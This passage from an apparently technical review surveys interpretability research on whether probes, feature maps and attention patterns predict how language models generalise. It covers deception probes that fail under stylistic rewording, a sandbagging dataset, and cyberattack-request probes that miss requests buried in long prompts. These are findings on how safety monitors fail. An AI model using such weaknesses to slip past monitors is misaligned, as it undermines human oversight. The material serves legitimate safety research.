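| Right answer to a two-option question (TruthfulQA) | 0.891 | 0.731 |
| Whether an answer is unsafe (BeaverTails) | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| Whether an answer is unsafe (Toxic-chat) | 0.875 | 0.836 |
| Whether a maths solution will turn out correct | 0.818 | 0.780 |

This is good evidence that separately trained models arrange some kinds of information in similar ways, but weaker evidence that they represent their own behaviour alike. For example, a probe that predicts whether a maths solution will be correct could do well partly by detecting hard problems, which tend to be hard for every model.

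Transfer also sometimes failed even where the information was clearly present. No other model's probe beat chance by much on Llama-3.2-3B's TruthfulQA answers, although a probe trained on that model did well. On maths, probes from other models scored about 0.52 on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, while its own probe scored about 0.79. Probes generally transferred worse to models that did badly at the task. A probe from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters scored 0.948 on the 70-billion version, close to the 0.960 scored by the larger model's own probe, but the larger model's probe scored near chance on the smaller model.

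#### Learning a map between models

If two models belong to the same family but differ in size, a developer can instead learn a direct map from one model's activations to the other's. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, used maps of the form

*h*_B ≈ *h*_A *P* + *b*

and fitted the matrix *P* and the vector *b* on unlabelled text. A probe trained on the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, applied to the mapped activations of the 160-million one, was about as accurate as a probe trained on the larger model directly.

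Other tools transferred less well. An autoencoder needed further training after it was moved from a small model to a larger one, though starting from it reduced the computation needed to reach a high standard by 30% to 50%. Chen and colleagues also transferred vectors that make a model reply in a given language, which worked well for some languages and badly for others.

The maps did not make up for the smaller model's weaknesses. When the experimenters used them to feed GPT-2 small's activations into the later layers of GPT-2 medium, the prediction loss was 3.08, almost the same as GPT-2 small's own loss of 3.07 and clearly worse than GPT-2 medium's 2.77. The models still had enough in common for the later layers to use the mapped activations.

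### One model, different kinds of input

Changing the inputs can reduce a probe's performance more than changing the model. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, instructed Google's Gemma 3 models to answer questions either honestly or falsely and trained probes to distinguish the two. On clean test data, the probes had AUCs of at least 0.998 for all four model sizes. Kumar then told the models to answer in one of eight styles, such as a pirate's or a robot's. The average AUC fell to 0.759 for the 4-billion-parameter model and to 0.485, slightly worse than guessing, for the 27-billion-parameter model.

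More varied training data improved the probe's results on styles it had not been trained on. At layer 34 of the 27-billion-parameter model, a probe trained only on clean data averaged 0.921 on four of the styles. Adding the other four styles to the training data raised that average to 0.983. The earlier figure of 0.485 comes from layer 27, so most of the apparent improvement from 0.485 to 0.983 is due to the choice of layer.

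It is also unclear whether the probes detect deception at all. Between 29% and 41% of the supposedly deceptive answers to factual questions were correct, because the model had failed to lie. The probes scored these answers as highly as real lies. They may detect an instruction to deceive rather than a false answer, though that could still be useful to a monitor.

The probes also did not transfer between kinds of deception. In the 27-billion-parameter model, the probe trained on factual questions had an AUC of 0.147 on answers that contradicted the model's own estimated beliefs. An AUC that far below 0.5 means the probe usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than deceptive ones.

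Suppose the first coordinate of an activation vector tracks deception and the second tracks a curt style. If the training data contain only deceptive, curt answers at (1, 1) and honest, chatty ones at (0, 0), then probes with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) both separate them perfectly. On new data with deceptive, chatty answers at (1, 0) and honest, curt ones at (0, 1), the first probe has an AUC of 1 and the second has an AUC of 0. The training data underspecify the probe, just as fine-tuning data can underspecify a whole model.

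#### Finding the directions that transfer

If this explanation is right, choosing better directions should improve transfer without any change to the model. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A probe trained on role-played deception was applied to three other datasets. Its AUC was 0.874 when the model was asked to confirm an insider trade, 0.706 on reports about insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms.

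They then split the training activations into principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. Using labels from the target dataset, they searched the first 100 components for a subset that transferred well, and found that 8 to 15 were enough. The probe still learned its weights from role-play alone, but its AUC rose to 0.929 on the insider trading reports and 0.832 on sandbagging, close to the AUCs of probes trained on those datasets.

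A developer may have no labels for the new setting. Yoo and Skapars therefore asked a language model to look at the examples at either end of each component and rate how likely the contrast between them was to hold in other settings. A probe restricted to the 19 top-rated components closed 78% of the gap between the ordinary probe and the best subset of components for insider trading reports, but only 25% for sandbagging. This result is promising for a method that uses no target data, although the study covers one model and one training dataset.

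#### Short prompts and long ones

Longer prompts caused even worse failures in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. A linear probe trained on short prompts missed 13.69% of these requests in short prompts and 99.13% in very long ones, where the request was hidden among whole code repositories.

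The probe scored every token and took the average, so a harmful request could have little effect on the score of a long prompt. If harmful tokens score 5 and harmless ones −1, a prompt with 50 of each averages 2, but one with 50 harmful tokens among 100,000 averages about −1.

Kramár and colleagues also tried the same kind of linear probe but scored each prompt by the highest moving average of its token scores. This probe missed only 1.73% of the long attacks, so the information was still readable and the overall average had hidden it. But it flagged 13.55% of harmless long prompts, up from 0.5% with the overall average. A more complex probe, which weighted the tokens within short windows, missed 3.03% of the long attacks and flagged 1.23% of the harmless long prompts.

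Training on long prompts also cut the miss rate of another probe, which learned how much weight to give each token, from 87.88% to 1.34%, but training cost 22 times as much.

### Readable information may go unused

A successful transfer shows that a property can be read linearly from the second model's activations, in a form similar enough for the original probe to work. It does not show that either model uses the information. In the earlier example of two networks with the same hidden layer but readouts [1, 0] and [1, 5], a probe for *x*₂ would transfer perfectly, although the first network's output does not depend on *x*₂.

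Tsatsos did not measure how any of the models responded to harmful requests, so the probe results are consistent with a successor refusing all of them or answering all of them.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on model internals, lists several reasons why a probe's accuracy is weak evidence that the model uses the property being probed. The probe may detect something that merely correlates with the property, later layers may never use the information, and a flexible enough probe can fit noise. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains that researchers can check for some of these problems with control tasks, which give words random labels. If a probe learns the random labels almost as well as the real ones, its accuracy is weak evidence about the representation. To test whether a model uses a property, Elazar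 and colleagues removed the probe's direction from the activations and measured how much the model's performance changed.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, applied a finer version of this test to a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They gave the model factual statements with an instruction to judge them deceptively, and split its activations into the features of a sparse autoencoder. Each feature *i* has a direction *d*ᵢ and an activation *f*ᵢ. They ranked the features in two ways:

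probe alignment = | *w · d*ᵢ |

model sensitivity = average of | ∂*M* / ∂*f*ᵢ |

Here *w* is the probe's weight vector and *M* is the model's preference for answering "True" over "False". Only 12 of the 100 features with the greatest influence on the probe were also among the 100 with the greatest influence on the answer, though this is far more than the 0.6 expected by chance.

Tiwari and colleagues then removed sets of features by subtracting *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ from the activations. Removing features high on both lists changed the answer for 13% to 27% of statements, depending on how many they removed. Removing features high only on the probe's list changed about 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The shared features should have some advantage, because the researchers picked them partly for their effect on the answer. The gap was also smaller when they ranked the features on one half of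 the data and tested on the other half (12.2% against 8.5%). Still, a probe's weights alone were a poor guide to which features affected the model's answers.

A model can give a wrong answer even though a probe can read the right one from its activations. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on a language model's final layer identified the correct answer in 73.9% of the trials the model got wrong, compared with about 2% by chance.

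A failed probe doesn't prove that a model lacks the information or doesn't use it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the activations that correspond to the objects with those from another image changed the model's answer, even though probes could recover little about the count. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the activations that correspond to the objects, but replacing them no longer affected the answer.

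Intervening in both models is a better test of whether related models behave alike. Soligo and colleagues did this when they used a direction from one fine-tuned model to suppress misalignment in another. An experimenter could do the same with safety probes by removing the base model's safety direction from each of its successors and comparing how their refusals change. If one successor began to answer harmful requests and another did not, they would differ in how they use the information, even if the probe worked well on both.

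## Why do distributed representations make generalisation hard to predict?

In a distributed representation, each concept is spread over many units and each unit takes part in many concepts. Training that changes a model's response to one concept can therefore change its response to others. Two models can also respond alike to each concept on its own but differently to a combination. It is clear how this happens in small networks, but much less clear how often it explains unexpected behaviour in large ones.

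### Why learning one fact changes others

The simplest way to represent a set of things is to give each its own unit. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) calls this a local representation and argues for overlapping patterns of activity instead, partly because these generalise automatically. If a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, the connections from the chimpanzee pattern change. Gorillas have a similar pattern, so the network's prediction about gorillas changes too.

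Suppose one unit is active for all apes, and each species also has a unit of its own. All the connections to "likes onions" start at 0. Learning that chimpanzees like onions raises the connections from the ape unit and the chimpanzee unit to 0.5 each, so chimpanzees score 1 and gorillas score 0.5. If the network then learns that gibbons don't like onions, it lowers the connections from the ape unit and the gibbon unit by 0.25 each. Gibbons now score 0 and gorillas 0.25. Chimpanzees also drop to 0.75, although the new fact was only about gibbons.

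Hinton and colleagues point out that generalisation and interference are the same effect. People call it interference when the items are unrelated and the change does harm. Making the patterns perpendicular would prevent both interference and this kind of generalisation.

Whether a model extends a new fact about chimpanzees to gorillas depends on how much its patterns for the two overlap, and a test on chimpanzees can't reveal this. Models fine-tuned from one base start with the same overlaps, which is a reason to expect them to extend a new fact in similar ways. But fine-tuning can change the patterns, and so change how later facts generalise. Hinton notes in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* that many early demonstrations worked because the experimenter chose suitably similar patterns for different concepts. In a large language model, training determines the patterns, and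 developers have no complete list of which concepts overlap.

### Composition and superposition

Olah's (2023) informal note *Distributed Representations* argues that the term covers two strategies, compositional codes and dense codes. To represent objects in four colours and four shapes, a local code needs 16 units, one for each combination. A compositional code needs eight, one for each colour and one for each shape, and represents a green square by activating the units for green and square. A dense code needs four on-off units, because four bits have 16 possible settings.

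The compositional code helps a network generalise. If a later layer learns to respond to the green unit, it will respond to a green triangle even if the training data contained no green triangles. The dense code generally has no unit or direction for "green", so what a network learns about green squares may not apply to green triangles.

The dense code is an extreme form of superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units. A feature here is a property of the input, such as being in French or mentioning a dog. Olah argues that composition and superposition compete for the same space. With *m* on-off units, a network can store either about *m* features that combine freely or exponentially many items that never occur together. It can mix the two if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs.

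### Why store more features than dimensions?

A layer with *m* dimensions has room for only *m* perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with *m*. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks make use of this. They trained networks to compress a list of feature values *x* into a smaller vector *h* and then reconstruct it:

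*h* = *Wx*

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

Each column of *W* is the direction of one feature, *b* is a constant adjustment, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. In one experiment, each network had two dimensions for five features of differing importance. When the features were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. Without the ReLU, networks never stored more features than they had dimensions.

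In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through the smallest case. Two features, each present independently with probability *p*, share one dimension in opposite directions, so *h* = *f*₁ − *f*₂. The network reads *f*₁ as ReLU(*h*) and *f*₂ as ReLU(−*h*), which is correct unless both features are present. They then cancel, and the network misses both. The expected total error is 2*p*². If the network instead stores only one feature and always treats the other as absent, the error is *p*. Sharing therefore reduces the error from 0.01 to 0.0002 when *p* is 1%, but increases it when *p* is above 50%.

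Sparsity thus keeps the average error from superposition low on familiar inputs, because features that rarely occur together rarely interfere. But if two such features often occur together in a new deployment context, the network will often make an error that was rare in training.

In the same example, the best linear readout of *h* explains only half the variance of either feature, no matter how rare the features are. A researcher who relied on a linear probe could conclude that the network barely represents a feature that the nonlinear readout recovers almost perfectly.

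### Three features in two dimensions

Three features, A, B and C, can share two dimensions if their directions are 120° apart. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) uses the storage of three colours in two dimensions as an illustration. Let the directions be

*a* = (1, 0), *b* = (−½, √3/2), *c* = (−½, −√3/2)

The dot product of any two of these is −0.5. Suppose two developers start from the same frozen base and fine-tune classifiers to detect A. Both classifiers use the score *a · h*, but one reports A when the score is above 0.25 and the other when it is above 0.75.

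| Features present | Score along A | Threshold 0.25 | Threshold 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | No | No |
| A | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| B or C | −0.5 | No | No |
| B and C | −1 | No | No |
| A and B, or A and C | 0.5 | Yes | No |
| A, B and C | 0 | No | No |

The two classifiers agree on every input with a single feature, so tests that present one feature at a time can't distinguish them. They disagree when A occurs with just one of the other features. If each feature is present independently with probability *p*, they disagree on a fraction 2*p*²(1 − *p*) of inputs. For the same classifiers, this is about 0.02% in a context where *p* is 1% and 12.6% in one where *p* is 30%.

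When all three features are present, both classifiers miss A. The three directions add up to zero, so the activation vector is the same as for an input with none of the features, and no readout could distinguish the two. Every model that keeps this representation therefore shares the failure. The classifiers disagree over A and B because their readouts differ, which a developer could fix by training on such combinations.

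### Combinations that tests leave out

Testing every combination is impossible for a realistic number of features. A thousand features form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. Features are also harder to read from a layer when more of them are present at once. According to Shi and colleagues, a single linear map that recovers every feature needs a layer whose width grows nearly with the square of the number present at once. Twice as many features on an input can therefore require almost four times the width. Nonlinear methods can recover the features from a much narrower layer.

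An attacker can look for bad combinations of features by making a small change to the input that slightly activates many overlapping features. In the toy networks that Elhage and colleagues trained, vulnerability to such attacks more than tripled as superposition formed.

Shi and colleagues describe related experiments in which Stevinson and colleagues trained small classifiers separately on artificial data and tried attacks designed for one classifier on another. The success rate rose from 5% to 98% as correlations in the inputs pushed the classifiers towards the same arrangement of directions. When a layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the directions became perpendicular and none of 1,000 attacks worked. So models without a common base can share a weakness because they share this geometry. Models fine-tuned from one base start with the same geometry, so they would probably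 share such weaknesses too, unless fine-tuning rearranged the features.

### Fine-tuning one feature moves its neighbours

Overlapping directions can also cause side effects during fine-tuning. Suppose a developer wants the classifier for A to detect B as well, and trains it only on examples of B until B scores 1. Gradient descent adds a multiple of *b* to the readout, which becomes *a* + 1.5*b*. The score for A alone falls from 1 to 0.25, and the score for C falls from −0.5 to −1.25. With a threshold of 0.75, the classifier no longer detects A, even though the new data contained no examples of A. If the directions had been perpendicular, the scores for A and C would not have changed.

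Adding examples of A to the training data moves the error to other inputs. The three directions add up to zero, so the scores for A, B and C on their own must also add up to zero for any readout of this kind. If A and B both score 1, C must score −2. An input with both A and C then scores −1, so the classifier misses A there.

Two copies of one base model have the same overlaps, so the same training would have the same side effects in both. If A and B were perpendicular in a model from another pretraining run, that training would leave the model's score for A unchanged. A developer could therefore learn something about side effects in one fine-tuned model by testing another from the same base, provided the fine-tuning data were similar.

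### Readouts that the training data cannot tell apart

Training data also underspecify a readout when features always occur together. Suppose A is a mention of a weapon, B is a request for instructions, and every harmful request in the training data has both. The activation vector for a harmful request is then *a* + *b*, and many readouts give it a score of 1.

| Readout | A and B together | A alone | B alone |
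|---|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2*a* | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| 2*b* | 1 | −1 | 2 |

The readouts differ only on requests with one of the two features. If the readout starts at zero, gradient descent reaches *a* + *b*. If it starts at random values, any part perpendicular to *a* + *b* survives training, so copies can end up with different readouts. This may partly explain why BERT's randomly initialised classifiers led to different behaviour.

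Superposition makes this problem worse but doesn't cause it. If *a* and *b* were perpendicular, either one used as a readout would give harmful requests a score of 1, but A alone would score 1 on *a* and 0 on *b*. With the directions 120° apart, the corresponding scores for A alone are 2 and −1, a gap three times as large.

### Prominent features need not drive behaviour

Lampinen and colleagues found that the most prominent features in a model's activations need not be the ones that drive its behaviour, so using them to predict how the model will generalise can fail. Suppose a layer represents two independent, equally variable properties as (10*x*₁, *x*₂), and the readout is [0.1, 1]. The output is *x*₁ + *x*₂, so both properties affect it equally, yet *x*₁ accounts for 99% of the variance in the activations.

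This can also make similarity measures misleading. If another model represents its inputs as (10*x*₁, *x*₃), where *x*₃ is a third independent property, linear CKA between the two models is above 0.999, but with the same readout their outputs would have a correlation of only 0.5. Conversely, Liu and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues discuss, showed that two networks with exactly the same features in different arrangements can look less alike than networks that share only some of their features.

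Models may also not use the features that a probe can read, and some of those features don't come from training. Shi and colleagues cite a proof that a linear map can read every "both X and Y" combination of inputs from suitable random, untrained networks. They also describe neurons that respond to French text. Removing one such neuron increased prediction loss on French by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in a model with 6.9 billion.

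Researchers often simplify a representation to try to understand it, for example by keeping only the few directions along which activations vary most. Friedman and colleagues found that simplified descriptions can match a model on data like its training data but not elsewhere. If *x*₂ is nearly always 0 in familiar data, a description that keeps only *x*₁ will predict the output *x*₁ + *x*₂ almost perfectly there, but will fail wherever *x*₂ varies. Two models could therefore have the same simplified description and generalise differently because of what it leaves out.

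Sparse autoencoders may have a similar problem. One task requires GPT-2 small to work out which person in a sentence receives something. Autoencoders trained on text from that task captured the model's behaviour on it better than autoencoders trained on general text, though Shi and colleagues caution that the task-specific autoencoders had been tuned more thoroughly. They also report that autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests. So a good score on such tests doesn't show that an autoencoder has found the features the model uses.

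### Adding new cities to a map

In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, fine-tuning on one task sometimes failed to improve others that used the same representation. For the experiment, Core Francisco Park trained small transformers on questions about 5,075 real cities, identifying each city by a random number and never giving its coordinates. In five of the seven tasks, the model had to give the distance between two cities, the area of a triangle, an angle, a compass direction or a perimeter. In the other two, it had to say whether a city lay inside a shape or whether two lines crossed.

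A linear probe could recover the cities' coordinates from a trained model's activations. Models trained on a single task arranged the cities differently depending on the task. For example, the distance task produced thread-like shapes and the angle task produced a flat surface. Models trained on two or three tasks had much more similar geometry, with an average similarity (CKA) of about 0.85 in the later layers even when they had no tasks in common. In a model trained on all seven tasks, the two directions of greatest variation showed a recognisable world map.

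Park then invented 100 cities, together called Atlantis, in the Atlantic Ocean and fine-tuned the seven-task model on 100,000 questions about them, all from a single task. The data also included some of the original questions so that the model wouldn't forget its other tasks.

The training task determined whether the model could then use the new cities in other tasks. Training on angles improved answers about Atlantis on every task, but training on distances helped only with distances. When Park trained on pairs of tasks, every pair that did clearly worse than the better of its two tasks alone included distance.

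A probe trained on activations for 4,000 of the original cities located the Atlantis cities fairly well when the fine-tuning data didn't include distances, but its errors were almost ten times larger when the data did. A model that had Atlantis in its pretraining data placed the new cities as accurately as any others, so their position in the ocean didn't cause the larger errors. Training on distances may therefore have stored the new cities in the "hidden spaces" that Park suggests.

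A representation can look unified when a model answers questions but not behave like a unified one when the model is trained further. Two developers could start from the same seven-task model and teach it about the same new cities, one through angles and the other through distances. Each model would answer the kind of question it was trained on, but only one could reliably use the new cities in other tasks.

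The experiment is limited because the models are tiny, the evidence for hidden spaces is indirect, and only one of the seven tasks caused the problem. CKA between models trained on single tasks partly predicted which tasks would help which others, but this correlation doesn't explain why distance is different. A lack of dimensions also seems unlikely to be the cause, since the layers have 128 and a flat map needs only two.

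### Does distribution also make models more predictable?

Distributed representations make some behaviour easier to predict. Hinton and colleagues note that these representations let a network retrieve a memory from a partial or partly wrong description. When a network stores something new by changing many connections slightly, the effects on unrelated patterns mostly cancel out. Sharing representations across tasks can also make learning possible. In the city experiment, models failed to learn the line-crossing task alone but learned it when Park paired it with any other task.

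Interference between unrelated features is also much weaker in wide layers than in two dimensions. Two random directions in a layer with 4,096 units typically have a dot product of about 1/√4,096, or 0.016. If 40 other features are present, each at strength 1, together they typically change the score for A by about √40 × 0.016, or 0.1. The classifiers with thresholds of 0.25 and 0.75 would then disagree on only about 0.6% of inputs.

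This estimate is probably too optimistic for related features, because their directions are not random. If similar concepts have similar patterns, interference will be strongest between concepts close in meaning, such as a request for medical advice and a request for a dangerous dose. These are also the cases where a developer most needs a model to distinguish correctly.

The generalisation benefits of distributed representations also seem to come more from composition than from superposition. If Olah is right, a network generalises to new objects because it represents them with reusable parts, and superposition works against this by packing in extra features. Shi and colleagues found no general result showing that superposition improves generalisation or behaviour on unfamiliar data.

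### How much does superposition explain in large models?

Overlap between features probably explains only part of why generalisation is hard to predict. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear" what their results implied for real networks. They chose the features in their toy networks, so they could check how each one was stored. Nobody has a full list of the features in a large language model, so researchers have to estimate both the features and their overlaps.

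Individual neurons in language models often respond to several unrelated things. Superposition would produce such neurons, but so would rotating a set of perpendicular features, and they also arise in networks with spare capacity. Shi and colleagues report that nobody has measured how much each explanation contributes in a trained model.

Controlled experiments show that overlapping directions can make a network vulnerable to adversarial attacks, but it is unknown whether they are the main cause of this vulnerability in ordinary deep networks.

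Much of the unpredictability in related models can arise without superposition. Training data can leave a readout underspecified even when every feature has its own dimension, and in the linear networks that Braun and colleagues analysed, the same representation could support different functions. Interference between features isn't needed to explain why the BERT copies disagreed about word order. It is a more natural explanation for failures on unusual combinations of familiar things, but to establish this, a researcher would have to show that the features overlap and that separating them removes the failure.

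Larger models may not have less interference. In one set of toy experiments, doubling the number of dimensions doubled the number of features the network stored, so the number of features per dimension stayed about the same. If large language models also use their extra dimensions to store rarer features, interference could remain common for the rarest ones, which ordinary tests are least likely to include.

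## Can a model's internals predict how it will generalise?

In some controlled settings, a model's internals can predict how it will generalise. Researchers have used these internals to predict which of two known rules a small network will follow on unfamiliar inputs, and whether a language model's answer to an unusual prompt is right. Both methods require knowledge that developers of large models usually lack, such as a list of the rules a model might have learned.

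### Two rules that fit the same data

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. Under a counting rule, a string is valid if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, closing brackets never outnumber opening ones. Every training string was either valid under both rules, like `(())`, or invalid under both, like `()))`, so either rule fitted the training data perfectly. The test strings, such as `)(`, were valid under the counting rule but not the nesting rule.

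The models differed in their number of layers, attention heads per layer, weight decay, initial weights and order of examples. All of them got at least 99% of familiar strings right. On the test strings, one-layer models never learned the nesting rule, two-layer models mostly leaned towards it, and three-layer models varied widely. In the most extreme cases, the share of test strings that a model classified as invalid changed by more than 90 percentage points when only the initial weights or only the order of examples was different.

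Eighteen of the one-layer models called a test string valid if its first bracket was an opening one, which matches neither rule. This shortcut would get half of the invalid familiar strings wrong, so the models can't have relied on it for familiar strings. Li and colleagues suspect that it was left over from early in training and that later training suppressed it only on familiar inputs.

### Predicting the rule from attention

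An attention head gives each earlier position in the text a weight, and takes more information from positions with larger weights. Li and colleagues looked at these weights at the end of each string, where the model makes its decision. They searched for heads whose weights separated violations (positions by which closing brackets outnumber opening ones) from all other positions. If *a*(*j*) is the weight on position *j*, and *o*(*j*) and *c*(*j*) are the numbers of opening and closing brackets up to that point, a head does this when there is a threshold *t* such that

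*a*(*j*) ≥ *t* exactly when *o*(*j*) < *c*(*j*)

or the reverse. In `())(((`, only the third position is a violation, so a head with weights of 0.05, 0.05, 0.6, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 separates it from the rest. A head counted as hierarchical if it managed this on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both kinds of position.

Of the two- and three-layer models with at least one hierarchical head, 96% classified most of the test strings as invalid, as the nesting rule requires. But only 68% of the models that classified most of the strings as invalid had such a head. The other 32% may check nesting with almost uniform attention, which earlier work had shown is possible.

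Li and colleagues then made predictions about held-out models. They compared the hierarchical heads, as predictors, with five simpler attention statistics and with the training settings alone (layers, heads per layer and weight decay). The table shows the AUC for picking out models that followed the nesting rule.

| Predictor | Held-out models with familiar settings | Held-out models with new settings |
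|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

If a developer has already tested models made with the same settings, those settings are the best guide to how a new model will generalise. Internals are more useful when the settings are new, or when models differ only in their seeds. In every group of models that had the same number of layers and weight decay but generalised differently, those with a hierarchical head followed the nesting rule much more closely than those without one.

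A second task, turning English statements into questions, gave weaker results. A model could learn to move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. Both rules turn "The cat will chase the dogs that can swim" into "Will the cat chase the dogs that can swim?" But for "The cat that can swim will sleep", only the second rule gives a correct question, while the first gives "Can the cat that swim will sleep?" Li and colleagues analysed 79 models with about 19 million parameters each, which differed essentially only in their random seeds. They looked for attention heads in the first three layers that gave the main clause's auxiliary more than a fifth of their attention on most of the familiar sentences.

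The presence of such a head predicted use of the main-auxiliary rule with an AUC of 0.76. The reported precision and recall imply that 76% of the models with the head mostly followed this rule on unfamiliar sentences, compared with 40% of those without it. Checking for the head would help a developer choose between copies of a model, but it would not replace testing them.

### A pattern can predict a behaviour it suppresses

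A natural explanation is that the hierarchical heads carry out the nesting rule. To test this, Li and colleagues made every head attend equally to all earlier positions, then measured how often each model still followed the rule.

The result depended on the type of head. Some heads always gave more weight to violations, and models with these heads followed the nesting rule less closely after the change. Other heads, which Li and colleagues call sign-matching, gave more weight to violations only if the string's last position was a violation, and otherwise gave more weight to the other positions. Models with sign-matching heads followed the rule more closely after the change. Both types were about equally good signs that a model followed the rule, even though sign-matching heads hindered it from doing so.

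In the same way, fire engines are a good sign of a nearby fire, although they help to put it out. Suppose that in models that use the nesting rule, a sign-matching head subtracts 1 from the score for "invalid" and other components add 3, while models that use the counting rule have neither. The head then identifies the nesting models perfectly, but removing it raises their score from 2 to 3. Li and colleagues suggest that these heads may be a side effect of learning the nesting rule, or may malfunction on unfamiliar strings.

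Li and colleagues showed suppression after classifying heads by their behaviour on the *unfamiliar* strings. When they used familiar strings instead, which is all that a tester could do in advance, flattening attention tended to weaken the nesting rule for both types of head. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings consistently gave more weight to violations on unfamiliar ones. In the question task, removing the attention pattern changed behaviour by less than one percentage point. Li and colleagues therefore present the suppression as proof that something that predicts a model's behaviour need not cause it, and not as a general result.

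Their experiment also raises doubts about the common practice of testing explanations by removing a component and seeing what happens on familiar data. Flattening all the attention reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and the drop in a model's accuracy there was only weakly correlated (0.24) with the effect on unfamiliar strings. A component that looks unimportant on familiar data can therefore matter a great deal in a new context.

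### Predicting whether a single answer is right

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reached a more favourable conclusion about causal mechanisms. It used the activations of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to predict whether each of the model's answers was correct.

Their methods start from a simple algorithm for the task. To name the country a city is in, for example, a model might work out the country from the city's name and then write it down. The country is then a causal variable, an intermediate value that determines the answer. To find where the model stores it, they used a technique that swaps part of one input's activation vector into another's:

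*h*′ = (*I* − *Q*ᵀ*Q*) *h*_base + *Q*ᵀ*Q* *h*_source

The rows of *Q* are perpendicular unit vectors that span a subspace. The new vector *h*′ matches the source input inside that subspace and the base input everywhere else. If the subspace is the first coordinate, the base is (2, 5) and the source is (7, 1), then *h*′ is (7, 5). Training adjusts *Q* until the swap changes the model's answer as the algorithm predicts. For example, inserting the country from a prompt about Lima into a prompt about Paris should make the model answer "Peru".

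*Counterfactual simulation* uses this subspace to check a new answer:

1. Run the model on the new prompt and record its answer, say "Peru", together with its activations in the country subspace.
2. Pick several familiar prompts that the model answers correctly.
3. Insert the recorded activations into each of them and let the model finish.
4. Count how often it now answers "Peru".

If the answers to nine of ten familiar prompts change to "Peru", the score is 0.9, which suggests that the model computed the country in its usual way and that its answer to the new prompt is right. If only three change, the answer probably came from something else in the new prompt. The method doesn't require the correct answer to the new prompt or any examples of wrong answers, but it requires an extra run of the model for every familiar prompt.

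*Value probing* takes less compute. Huang and colleagues train a linear classifier on the same subspace to identify the variable's value, here the country, using familiar prompts that the model answers correctly. The score for a new prompt is the probability the classifier assigns to the most likely value. A probability of 0.95 for Peru suggests a correct answer, while 0.40 for Peru and 0.35 for Bolivia suggests that the subspace may not clearly encode one country.

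They compared these methods with two that ignore causal role. One uses the probabilities the model gives to its own output. The other is a linear probe, trained on right and wrong answers, that uses the activations at the end of the prompt. They also trained the same kind of probe on the activations at the location of the causal variable. They used five tasks, each with two prompt changes that lowered the model's accuracy. The table gives AUCs for one change to each of four tasks.

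| Task and change | Output probabilities | Probe at end of prompt | Probe on causal variable | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a price within a range? New currency symbol | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.693 | 0.777 | 0.856 |
| Which country is a city in? Examples all from Suriname | 0.693 | 0.858 | 0.917 | 0.652 | 0.931 |
| Multiple-choice exam questions, with a misleading extra option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.694 | 0.774 | 0.810 |
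| Refuse to discuss Harry Potter, with a reworded request | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.650 | 0.649 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes and raised the average AUC by 13.84% over earlier methods, mainly because its AUC fell less when the prompts changed. On prices with the usual currency symbol, the probe at the end of the prompt did better, with an AUC of 0.955 compared with 0.907 for counterfactual simulation. A developer who chose between the two using familiar prompts would have picked the probe, which did much worse than counterfactual simulation on new prompts.

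In the country task, Huang and colleagues varied how much the change lowered the model's accuracy by using example cities from different countries. The model answered 89% of questions correctly with examples from Vietnam and 72% with examples from Suriname. The AUC of the output probabilities fell from 0.903 to 0.693, while that of counterfactual simulation stayed nearly the same (0.932 and 0.931).

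But reading a causal variable doesn't guarantee a robust prediction. The score of the probe on the causal variable fell from 0.955 to 0.693 when the currency symbol changed, and value probing often did no better than the methods that ignored causal role. Some variables in early layers strongly affected answers but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it goes on to make a mistake. Counterfactual simulation may be more robust because the model's own later layers interpret the variable, rather than a separately trained classifier.

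### When does a prediction need a cause?

Li and colleagues found correlation sufficient, while Huang and colleagues found causal variables more reliable. These findings may not conflict, because the two studies predict different things. The bracket study predicts the general rule each model will follow on a whole class of inputs. The language model study predicts whether each answer is correct, and can do so only after the new prompt arrives.

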